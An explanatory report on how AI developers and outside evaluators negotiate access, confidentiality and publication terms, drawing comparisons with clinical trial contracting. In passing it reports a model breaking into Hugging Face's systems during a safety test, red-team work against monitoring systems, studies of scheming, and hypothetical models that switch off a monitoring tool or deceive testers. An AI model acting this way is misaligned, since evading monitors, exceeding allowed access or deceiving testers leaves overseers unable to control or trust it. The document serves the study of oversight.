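# Contracting delays in independent evaluation of AI systems, and what clinical research shows about shortening them

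## What must be signed before an outsider can test an AI model?

Companies that build large AI models, called developers here, test them for dangerous abilities before release, and many also let third-party evaluators run tests. A third-party evaluator is a person or organisation, separate from the developer, that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Anyone can probe a released model by opening an account, but an unreleased model stays on the developer's own systems, and the developer usually grants access only after both sides have signed terms on confidentiality, access and publication. These terms take time to negotiate, and they also determine how much the evaluator may tell the public afterwards. Clinical research has long had a similar problem, because drug trials wait for contracts and ethics approvals at every participating hospital. Research institutions have tried standard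 contracts and shared ethics review to shorten the wait.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators' access as still dependent on the developer's discretion. Some rules now limit that discretion. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to using qualified independent evaluators, and an Illinois statute requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. But the European code asks for "appropriate access" without defining it, and *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google, finds the same gap across the field. The developer and the evaluator have to settle by contract whatever the rules leave open.

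### Who the evaluators are and what they do

The field is small. METR, a nonprofit, measures how far AI agents can carry out substantial tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Irregular specialises in cybersecurity and SecureBio in biological risk. Large consultancies have also started to do this work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists Accenture beside METR and SecureBio. Governments have their own testers. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models assessed by the UK's AI Security Institute between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Academics also take part, as do individual specialists, some of whom are red-teamers, who attack a model's safeguards to find out what gets through. Several of these groups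 may test the same model. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers of its reasoning model o3.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of external testing. In an independent evaluation, an outside team tests a model with its own methods and reaches its own findings. Teams did this for GPT-5 on subjects ranging from scheming to offensive hacking. In a methodology review, evaluators check the developer's methods and evidence instead of running the tests themselves. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. To estimate how dangerous a malicious actor could make the model, OpenAI itself retrained it for harm, using infrastructure that few outsiders have. Evaluators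 examined the procedure over several weeks and recommended changes. OpenAI made some of them and published its reasons for declining the rest.

The remaining form is expert probing, in which specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and score the results. Biology experts did this for GPT-5, using a helpful-only version that answers harmful requests as readily as harmless ones, and judged how much it would help a novice. Expert probing differs considerably from an audit. In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguished between outsiders who check a developer's claims and outsiders who provide expertise or extra labor. Freedom to publish matters far more to those who check claims.

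In a newer arrangement, an embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access to internal systems. METR first tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four participating organisations that November.

The depth of access varies as much as the kind of work. An evaluator with black-box access sends the model prompts and reads its answers. Grey-box access adds some view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or the ability to retrain the model on new data. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained network. Hurel and colleagues argue that each step up allows a more rigorous test but carries a greater security risk, so contracts for more informative evaluations tend to be harder to negotiate.

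### From first contact to publication

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a model that will launch in a couple of months. Companies divide the work differently, but a typical division looks like this.

| Step | Who acts | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Evaluator; developer's safety team | Evaluator builds tests and tries them on public models |
| NDA | Lawyers on both sides | Test-building continues |
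| Scope | Evaluator; safety team | Lawyers start drafting the access agreement |
| Access agreement | Lawyers, with advice from the safety and security teams | Security checks; payment terms |
| Security checks | Developer's security team; evaluator's technical staff | Access agreement; payment terms |
| Payment or credits | Developer's finance staff; evaluator's management | Access agreement; security checks |
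| Account set-up | Developer's engineers and security team | Final preparation of tests |
| Testing | Evaluator, with the safety team answering questions | Drafting of the report |
| Review of the draft | Developer's safety, legal and security teams | Developer repairs the faults that testing found |
| Publication | Evaluator; developer's communications team | Developer publishes its own summary |

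Either the developer or the outside evaluator can make the first approach. Secrecy starts at that point, because even the existence of a model may be news. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from before February 2025, describes using a code name for each company, another for each pre-release exercise, and lists naming the staff who need to know.

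The next document is the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a party to share confidential information it received from the other. It has to come early, because an evaluator can hardly propose tests for a model it knows nothing about. OpenAI has its evaluators sign one for that reason. The two sides can then discuss which risks to test, on which version of the model, and with which safeguards on or off. The version matters a good deal. OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints of o3 (snapshots from the middle of development) as well as the final candidates for launch. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

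The access agreement is the contract that sets which models, data, systems and staff the evaluator may use, for how long and under what security rules. Charnock and colleagues propose that it also cover the evaluator's independence and legal protection, and include a procedure for requesting more access partway through. Evaluators need such a procedure. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they planned two days on site but needed six, and OpenAI had to agree to the extra visits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, sets out terms under which Transluce may request more access at any point, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

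Security checks can run while the lawyers negotiate. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to show that they can handle privileged access before they receive any, which seems reasonable because attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The checks can extend to individuals. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who works on site, and may screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. This is slightly awkward because the company being evaluated gets a say in whether its evaluators are independent enough.

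The agreement must settle who pays for the computing, even when the evaluator receives no fee. OpenAI offers every evaluator compensation that never depends on the results, either as direct payment or as credits for using its models. Some evaluators decline payment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free access and usage from companies. Transluce likewise receives no fee for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

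Engineers at the developer set up the evaluator's account. They issue credentials, connect the right checkpoint and, where the scope calls for it, remove safeguards. They may also have to switch off logging to keep the evaluator's test questions secret. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and spoil the test. The AI Security Institute therefore asks developers to guarantee that they will not log its work.

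Testing itself can be quick. The institute's lightest tier of automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard round of tests with manual work took one to two weeks, and expert red-teaming or studies with human subjects took several weeks. The institute achieved these times by finishing its methods, and even draft reports of results, before it received the model. An evaluator can therefore do most of its preparation before it gets access, but it must still wait for a signed contract, because no sensible security team issues credentials before the contract and the checks are complete. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that access before release has only rarely begun more than a few weeks ahead of launch, so a slow negotiation can directly reduce the time left for testing before launch.

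After testing, the developer reads the draft report, and the contract determines what it can do with the draft. An approval right lets the developer block publication until it consents. A redaction right is narrower and lets the developer remove specified information but not block the report. In its 2025 account, OpenAI said that it reviews and approves evaluators' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and wrote the public version only after the companies had approved what non-public information it could disclose. The developer may also want time to fix the problems evaluators find. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for evaluators include a period for such fixes before publication.

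At publication, the evaluator releases its report, and the developer often adds a summary to its system card, the document released with a model that describes its abilities and safety tests. Meta-transparency, an evaluator's right to tell the public what limits, refusals and redactions it worked under, helps readers know what is missing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had removed this evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the same right an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI.

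### What each side wants from the terms

Developers worry first about trade secrets. Anyone who stole a model's weights would gain the product of an enormous investment. Hurel and colleagues also list other ways secrets can be lost, such as accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after the project ends. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. An evaluator on site can also learn how the engineers think about a problem, which is harder to protect.

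Developers and the public largely share an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities contained. An evaluator may hold a helpful-only model and working methods for getting harmful answers out of it, and the AI Security Institute accepts that its work could produce a system riskier than the one it received. Launch plans are a more ordinary concern, since an evaluator with a checkpoint knows that a product is coming and roughly how good it is.

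Evaluation also creates a legal risk, because if an evaluator writes down that a safeguard failed, a court may later order someone to produce the document. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, which had to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. They add that while evaluation stays voluntary, only the developers who agree to it take on this risk. That is a fair complaint about incentives but a weaker argument for secrecy, since evaluations are meant to find such failures, and the same paper concludes that developers will largely have to accept the risk. Finally, evaluation takes up the time of safety and security staff, who are busiest before a launch.

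The evaluator's needs conflict with much of this. It needs freedom to publish, because a report that the developer can suppress is of little use to the public. It also needs enough time and deep access to the model. The AI Security Institute asks for a helpful-only version alongside the version for release, control over the safeguards, the ability to retrain the model, and regular conversations with the staff who know it best. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, reports that evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time. Many would also like a safe harbour, which is a promise that the developer will not sue them for testing within the agreed scope.

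Parties who expect to arrange repeated evaluations can use a template or master agreement instead of negotiating a full contract each time. A template agreement is a standard contract, written in advance, that many parties can sign with little or no change. A master agreement is one that two parties negotiate once, so that each later project needs only a short add-on. Charnock and colleagues recommend templates to reduce the effort of setting up each assessment. Templates save effort by settling disputed points in advance, but a template that favoured the developer on those points would do so for every evaluator who signed it.

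### How a clinical trial starts

A clinical trial tests a drug, device or treatment on people, and a large one recruits patients at many hospitals. The sponsor, often the company that makes the drug, writes the study plan and chooses the sites. It then negotiates a contract, called a clinical trial agreement, with the hospital or university that runs the trial at each site, so a trial at fifty hospitals can mean fifty negotiations over much the same text. They bargain over the payment for each patient, the cost of treating anyone the trial injures, ownership of data and inventions, confidentiality, and when the site's researchers may publish.

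Each site also needs ethics approval before research on people can start. In the United States, this comes from a committee called an institutional review board (IRB). Its members weigh the risks to participants against the likely benefits, read the consent form, and can demand changes or refuse approval. Traditionally, every hospital's board reviewed the same study plan separately. With a single IRB, one board's decision covers every site, and each of the other institutions signs a reliance agreement, a contract accepting that board's review. A site can work on its contract and ethics approval at the same time, but it needs both before it can enrol its first patient. The time from deciding to begin a study until work can begin is called start-up time, a term that also fits AI evaluations.

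Clinical research is a useful comparison because in both fields a company gives access to outsiders whose findings may hurt it. A drug company may have spent a decade on a compound that a hospital's researchers then find useless or harmful. The company controls the drug, the money and much of the data, as an AI developer controls the model, and both want a say over confidentiality and publication. Hospitals and drug companies have also negotiated these agreements often enough for researchers to measure what happened when institutions changed the paperwork.

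The comparison with clinical trials is inexact in some ways. Hospitals usually carry out the sponsor's study plan, while an AI evaluator often designs its own tests. An IRB protects the participants and does not audit the sponsor's claims, so it has no close counterpart in AI evaluation. A drug company normally cannot sell its product without trials, so it has a strong reason to get the contracts signed. An AI developer can usually launch without an outside evaluation, and may do so if the negotiation takes too long.

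## How long does an AI evaluation take to start, and how much of the delay is legal?

Nobody appears to have published a dataset of how long AI developers and evaluators take to agree terms. Clinical researchers have timed their own contracts in some detail, but the evidence for AI consists of dates scattered across announcements, news stories and evaluators' reports. Measuring the delay properly would require knowing when someone offered each evaluation, when both sides signed, and when the evaluator first used the model or entered the building. Published accounts rarely give more than two of these dates. These cases from 2026 have enough public dates to calculate an interval.

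| Case | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four embedded evaluators | Public pledge, 12 September | Announcement of signed agreements, 16 November | 65 days |
| Transluce at OpenAI, after agreement | Announcement of its pilot, 13 November | Planned start of access, early December | At least 18 days |
| Transluce at OpenAI, whole wait | Public pledge, 12 September | Planned start of access, early December | At least 80 days |
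| METR at Anthropic | Public commitment, between 1 and 12 September | Anthropic's statement that access has started, 15 October | 33 to 44 days |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Agreement on scope, 29 July | Publication of findings, 26 August | 28 days, including the work itself |

None of these intervals measures contracting alone.

### Sixty-five days at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that the company would embed independent evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the pledge as a response to a similar one from Anthropic. On 16 November, 65 days later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The wait was about one and a half times as long as Transluce's six-week pilot will be, and about half as long as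 the four months that Apollo Research plans to spend at OpenAI with a team of six.

The 65 days are at best an upper limit on the time spent on contracts, because the parties had much else to settle. They had to decide what each evaluator would examine. Apollo took on the question of whether models could covertly work against their developer, Transluce took OpenAI's own alignment tests, and METR took misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI had to arrange a secure place for outsiders to work and decide which employees they could speak to. The evaluators had to find staff who could leave other projects for weeks or months. OpenAI also had little to copy from, since no standards exist for embedded evaluations, as the company pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers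 worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Lawyers probably had to write most of this down, so it is hard to say where the legal delay begins. Suppose an evaluator wants to interview any employee and the developer wants to approve the names first. The disagreement would appear as two weeks of contract edits, but the lawyers did not cause it, and better standard wording would not end it unless the wording also settled who chooses the interviewees. Some delay is legal in a narrower sense, such as waiting for a busy legal department or arguing over liability clauses that neither side's researchers care about. The public dates do not separate the two kinds of delay.

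The 65-day figure is an upper limit only if OpenAI first approached the evaluators on or after 12 September. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's pledge. The company's staff may therefore have been working towards a different promise with a different starting date. Altman had also promised "employee-like access", while researchers told NPR that the November terms fell well short of it. OpenAI therefore took up to 65 days to agree to narrower access than its chief executive had offered, and it is unknown how long the full offer would have taken.

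The end date is also uncertain. Transluce announced its agreement on 13 November, three days before OpenAI announced the whole group, so the later date may partly reflect the publicity schedule. METR's arrangement was less complete. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that it *intends* to conduct two assessments with METR and has only "preliminarily agreed" to one of them, a test of its monitoring systems. The METR proposal that OpenAI links to for that test is dated 14 October, and a month later the two organisations still had details to settle.

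Access did not start as soon as the parties agreed, either. Transluce expected it to start in early December, at least 18 days after it announced the pilot and at least 80 days after Altman's pledge. Transluce does not explain the wait, but OpenAI had to approve each staff member before the pilot and was to supply on-site devices and a workspace, so vetting and equipment are the obvious possible causes. The American Thanksgiving holiday also fell in those weeks. The contract requires the vetting, but negotiating the contract faster would not shorten it.

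### Anthropic moved faster, with an evaluator already inside

Anthropic wrote on 15 October that it had started to give METR employee-like access, and that it had committed to stronger outside assessment "last month". Altman's pledge of 12 September responded to that commitment, so Anthropic must have made it between 1 and 12 September. That is 33 to 44 days before the 15 October statement, or about half to two-thirds of the 65 days OpenAI took to announce contracts. The real difference may be larger, because OpenAI's announcement of contracts doesn't necessarily mean that access had begun.

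The 33 to 44 days measure how long Anthropic took to widen an existing relationship with METR, so they do not necessarily show that its lawyers were quick. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a little-known news site. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also puts METR there for eleven weeks between August and October. METR had therefore been working there for roughly three weeks or more when Anthropic made its commitment, and some confidentiality terms and security arrangements must already have covered that work.

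That relationship went back at least to 2023, when METR tested Anthropic's models, and the work had become regular over the past year. METR lists a review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025 and others in March and May 2026. One of its employees also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, work that METR published in March. On 15 October, at least 33 days after its commitment, Anthropic was still in "early discussions" with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is weak evidence that newcomers wait longer than established partners, since Anthropic may have approached the newcomers later.

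OpenAI also already knew at least two of the four organisations well. Apollo Research had worked with it on several studies of scheming. METR published a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring systems on 22 October, in the middle of the 65 days. An employee of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had helped to carry out that test. An evaluator that had never dealt with OpenAI might have waited longer than 65 days to agree this new kind of access.

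The quickest case followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. The news digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that researchers from METR and Redwood Research agreed the scope of an outside investigation with OpenAI on 29 July, worked on its premises for six days and published their account on 26 August, 28 days after the agreement. Since the break-in also happened in July, the parties needed at most four weeks to agree the scope. Only the day before, METR had published an outline of the access that such investigations might require.

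OpenAI had unusual reasons to hurry because the press and its own staff were asking what had gone wrong. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training, which was quite possibly the hardest part to negotiate. Still, the case is evidence that contracts alone need not delay serious access for months, since a developer that badly wants an evaluation and knows the evaluators can settle the terms in weeks.

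### What is known about the legal work itself

Hardly anyone has described the negotiations from the inside. A partial account comes from Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm that advised METR on its spring pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The firm helped METR structure the project and negotiate the agreements, which had to cover technical access to each company's models and non-public information about the models' abilities and safeguards. The project led to the Frontier Risk Report, which runs to more than 300 pages.

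METR evidently thought this too much legal work to handle alone. The announcement is otherwise little help, because the firm gives no dates, hours or fees for the negotiations and had an interest in advertising the job. The need for outside counsel does suggest that the burden falls unevenly. METR could presumably afford the help, since by August it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. An academic group with one grant could not easily pay lawyers to negotiate with four of the richest companies in the industry. It might instead sign whatever the developer sent, which would be very quick but would not get it a good contract.

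A 2026 experiment with a Google model offers a different kind of evidence, because its designers tried to replace some of the trust between evaluator and developer with technology. The main participants were Google, the privacy software developer OpenMined, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage has led since its launch in January 2026. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, has thirty authors, led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, and came out on 27 August. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* summarises it in detail.

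The participants wanted to keep the evaluator's questions secret from the developer and the model secret from the evaluator. Testing through the developer's ordinary interface exposes the questions, while handing over the weights exposes the model. According to the report, no developer is known to have handed over weights to protect an evaluator's questions. In the pilot, both sides put their secrets into a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read. Special hardware confirms which program is running there.

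An enclave will run even a bad program as written, so the two sides first had to agree on the code, which also contained trade secrets. OpenMined broke the code into small pieces, let each owner hide the sensitive ones, and restricted the hidden pieces to approved operations with no network access. An evaluator can then approve code it cannot fully read, knowing that the code cannot send the test questions out. The enclave starts only after both sides have approved the code and decided who will receive the results. AVERI used the system to run unused safety questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium, on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions.

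The paper estimates that this protection adds under 5% to the computing required, based on tests of the same type of NVIDIA chip rather than measurements from the pilot. The burden came instead from "the procedural overhead and human coordination required for legal agreements and code review". The secure computation was also quick in a much smaller version that OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute ran in 2024. It took just over a minute, using GPT-2, an old and tiny model, and five rows of test data.

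The pilot cannot show what share of the effort was legal, because the report groups legal agreements with code review and the published summary gives no number of days for either. Code review was unusually hard. Rebuilding the Gemini model entirely from openly available components was too large an engineering task, and AVERI had to accept that it could not inspect some of Google's code. A first attempt also takes more meetings than later ones. On the other hand, Google had made this model generally available a year earlier, and a contract to evaluate an unreleased model could well be harder to negotiate.

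The pilot does show that the agreements remained a major burden even when neither side had to reveal its main secret to the other. Encryption can keep an evaluator from copying the weights, but the parties still have to agree on who may publish the score. Google and AVERI published no scores.

### Delays with other causes

Some of the delay has always come from engineering problems. When METR tested Anthropic's models in 2023, METR was still a small team and Anthropic was growing fast. A person who had worked on the METR side later recalled that Anthropic was rebuilding its deployment systems at the time, which made it hard to keep the model running for outsiders with the right access controls. The evaluators' contacts also kept changing as both organisations hired and reassigned staff. By this account, a developer can grant access with very little effort once the systems exist. This is one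 person's memory of an early collaboration and should not be taken as a description of 2026, but it does show how an evaluation can stall even after all the contracts are signed.

Staff time is a more lasting problem. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* says that developers may lack people with experience in setting up safeguards for outside access, and that those who have it may be too busy. The paper suggests a dedicated liaison to coordinate the evaluation. It also predicts that common standards would reduce the time spent negotiating terms, which is sensible, but it gives no timings to support this. If the main obstacle is that nobody at the developer is responsible for answering the evaluator's emails, a liaison could shorten start-up time as much as a better contract would.

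Evaluators can cause delays too, because they may not be ready to start until long after the legal work is finished. In July 2026, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) about a request for a harder cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to build the test responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

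The model may also not be ready to test until shortly before launch. The evaluator can start only when both the contract and the model are ready, so the testing time depends on whichever comes later. Suppose a developer will launch on day 60, the contract is finished on day 40 and the model is ready on day 50. The evaluator gets ten days. Finishing the contract on day 10 would add no testing time, because the evaluator would still be waiting for the model. But if the model is ready on day 20, finishing the contract on day 20 instead of day 40 doubles the testing time from 20 days to 40.

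So the value of faster contracting depends on how early developers are willing to share a model. Apollo Research has argued for testing much earlier, on intermediate checkpoints, because signs of scheming may appear there and vanish before the final version. It adds that these tests can run alongside training without delaying a release. If developers did this, contracting speed would matter more than it does now, because the model would usually be available before the contract was signed.

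### Too little time after access

Evaluators complain at least as much about the conditions they face once they have access. Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its cap on requests. Under such limits, five days of access may amount to two or three days of useful testing.

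The time evaluators get with a model varies a good deal. *Expanding External Access* notes that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other evaluations have lasted more than twenty business days. In the 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access for any outside evaluator of its model o3 was more than two weeks. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, reported more than three weeks for its own model, and xAI had commissioned no outside testing before release. Because the survey asked only for the longest access, the typical evaluator may have had less.

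A testing window can be short for reasons other than slow contracting. A developer can sign a contract in January, finish the model in June and launch it a week later. Apollo and the AI Security Institute had a few days to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both were already experienced evaluators, so first-time paperwork is an unlikely explanation, although the dates of their agreements are not public. Developers also have a reason to keep evaluations brief however good the contract is, because longer ones take up staff time and can interfere with the release schedule.

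Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, gave Axios one explanation for most of these problems. Companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side", and Chan attributes the short windows and limited connections to that dependence. METR staff made a similar point some years ago, when they ranked developers' willingness to share access and information as a bigger bottleneck than METR's own capacity. The explanation fits xAI's answer to the survey well, because contract negotiations can't cause the delay if the developer never starts them. It also fits the July investigation, where OpenAI wanted an outside account and the terms were agreed within weeks.

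It works less well for the 65 days. By the autumn OpenAI had publicly committed to embedded evaluators, and the agreements still took up to nine weeks. Reluctance could have lengthened the negotiations, if the company was bargaining down what Altman had offered, but so could the difficulty of the task, since four organisations were negotiating a kind of access with no accepted standard. The dates can't distinguish between these causes. A faster signature wouldn't have ruled out reluctance either, because an evaluator that fears losing access has good reason to accept a developer's first draft.

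## What do confidentiality and publication clauses let a developer control?

On 19 November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with organisations that test its models before release. The terms that developers draft for evaluators are rarely public. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and does not match them to particular evaluators. Their wording suggests that they come from at least two kinds of agreement, a services contract in which the evaluator is a "Supplier" and what looks like an NDA for researchers. The two give evaluators noticeably different rights once a model is public.

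### What the evaluator has to keep secret

Under the services contract, confidential information includes anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, finances, products, customers or research. Any company that gives outsiders access would ask for that much. But the definition also covers the evaluator's own work product, which presumably means the tests, data and reports it produces under the contract. If an evaluator measures how well a model can break into computers, the result is OpenAI's confidential information, even though nobody at OpenAI knew it beforehand.

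OpenAI may own the evaluator's work. The contract lets the evaluator use that work for research, teaching and academic publication, but it also provides for the case where OpenAI "licenses back" this right, which makes sense only if OpenAI owns the work. The use must also be non-commercial. This could be a problem for evaluators that sell their services, since they could not rely on this clause to sell their findings to an insurer, for example.

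The outputs of unreleased models are also confidential, as is any work the evaluator creates with those models. The agreement's own "terms and conditions" are confidential too, so an evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers about OpenAI's right to stop the evaluator's report, unless that term was already public.

Both agreements exempt information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it properly received from someone else. The NDA also exempts information that the evaluator's staff develop independently, without having seen OpenAI's information. It allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception covers only compulsory disclosure, so an evaluator that wanted to warn a regulator about an alarming finding would need OpenAI's consent or the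 protection of some other law.

### When the evaluator may publish

Under the services contract, the evaluator must submit any publication for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI says its reviews are meant to check confidentiality and accuracy, but the published clause does not limit it to those checks or set a deadline. Since approval has to be in writing, OpenAI could hold up a report indefinitely by not replying.

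The NDA's restrictions lapse two years after OpenAI discloses a piece of information, so from August 2027 an evaluator could publish something it learned in August 2025. AI capabilities can change a lot in that time. METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with 50% reliability. It estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Less than eleven months later, its standard method gave about 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a very wide margin of error. A finding withheld for two years might still show that a company had ignored a warning, but it would be of little help to anyone deciding whether to trust the current model.

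The two-year limit does not apply to trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. In American law, a trade secret is broadly information that has value because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Training methods would easily qualify. A safeguard's failure rate is a less clear case, and the published clause does not designate anyone to settle a disagreement. An evaluator that publishes such a result after two years therefore risks being wrong about whether it is a trade secret.

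Releasing a model lets researchers publish some results sooner. Under the NDA, a researcher can publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a version that OpenAI has made "generally available". Under the services contract, outputs also lose their special status as non-public once the model is released, but the evaluator still needs written approval to publish. On a literal reading, one evaluator could need OpenAI's approval to publish a result that another could publish freely, even if both got it from the same public model.

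Neither agreement lifts its restrictions on results from versions that OpenAI never releases, and the services contract counts "versions and snapshots" as separate models. Suppose an early checkpoint deceives its testers in 20 of 100 runs, the developer retrains it, and the released version deceives them in none. Under the NDA, the evaluator could publish the results for the released version but would need approval to publish those for the checkpoint. Without that approval, readers would learn that the released model did not deceive its testers, but not that the developer had recently produced a version that did. The evaluator can repeat its tests on the public model, but those results come too late to affect the launch.

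### Six publication terms, ranked by control

A contract can give the developer much less power than the right to approve publication. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator is testing an unreleased model three weeks before launch. In 9 of 60 runs, the model switches off a monitoring tool by exploiting a flaw in the tool's settings. The evaluator concludes that the developer cannot rely on the tool to supervise this model. The table starts with the term that gives the developer the least control.

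| Term | What the developer may do | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Read the report shortly before publication | The whole finding, on the evaluator's chosen date |
| Comment | Suggest changes, which the evaluator may reject | The whole finding, perhaps with the developer's reply |
| Factual check | Require the evaluator to correct demonstrable errors | The same conclusion, but with 7 of 60 runs if the developer shows that the evaluator miscounted two |
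| Redaction | Remove specified information | The conclusion, without the flaw and perhaps without the number of runs |
| Delay | Postpone publication for a fixed period, here 90 days | The whole finding, about ten weeks after launch |
| Approval | Stop publication until it consents | Whatever the developer accepts, which may be nothing |

Delay ranks above redaction here because pre-release testing is mostly meant to inform decisions around the launch, but the order is debatable. A business deciding whether to use the model at launch would rather have the conclusion on time without the technical details, while a researcher who builds monitoring tools might prefer to wait for the full account.

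The breadth of a redaction right also matters. If the right covered only details that would help an attacker, the developer could remove only the flaw in the settings. If it covered all non-public information, the developer could also remove the number of runs and the purpose of the tool, leaving a conclusion that nobody could check. Anthropic had a right this broad over METR's assessment of October 2026. A right to delay publication with no end date gives the developer the same control as a right to approve it.

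Even when a developer checks a report only for factual errors, the two sides can disagree about what counts as one. Suppose the report says that monitoring failed because the tool was off, but a member of staff would have noticed within a minute. The evaluator may consider that finding a judgement, while the developer calls it an error that needs correcting. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that developers should be able to correct errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions, but only at set points in the process. Where appropriate, the final record would include the developer's objections and the auditor's responses. An arbitrator or a standards body would settle disputes about redactions.

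Unlike the right to redact, the right to approve publication also lets a developer hide that there was a finding at all. Readers can see a blacked-out paragraph and ask about it, but if the developer blocks the whole report and the contract is confidential, the public may never know that an evaluation took place.

### How OpenAI has used its approval right

METR's reports on GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (published the same day as OpenAI's contract excerpts) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) all open with a note on independence. According to the notes, METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve each text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The two later reports add that METR could freely publish the parts that relied only on public access or information, which fits the published NDA. For conclusions about risk that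 depended on non-public information, OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block us". METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluations as robust formal oversight.

These terms were still better than those of METR's first pilots with GPT-4 and Claude in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR then had no right to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. The public learned of some limits on the GPT-4 work from OpenAI's own system card, which acknowledged that the evaluators could not retrain the model and never had the final version.

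By METR's account, OpenAI used its power sparingly. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and not approving METR's conclusions about safety. METR says that it changed no conclusion, and did not alter its tone, because of the reviews. In an online comment on the GPT-5 report, METR's Lucas Sato listed what the organisation had redacted:

- further details and the specific wording of an "assurance checklist";
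- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning;
- some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August, six days before publication.

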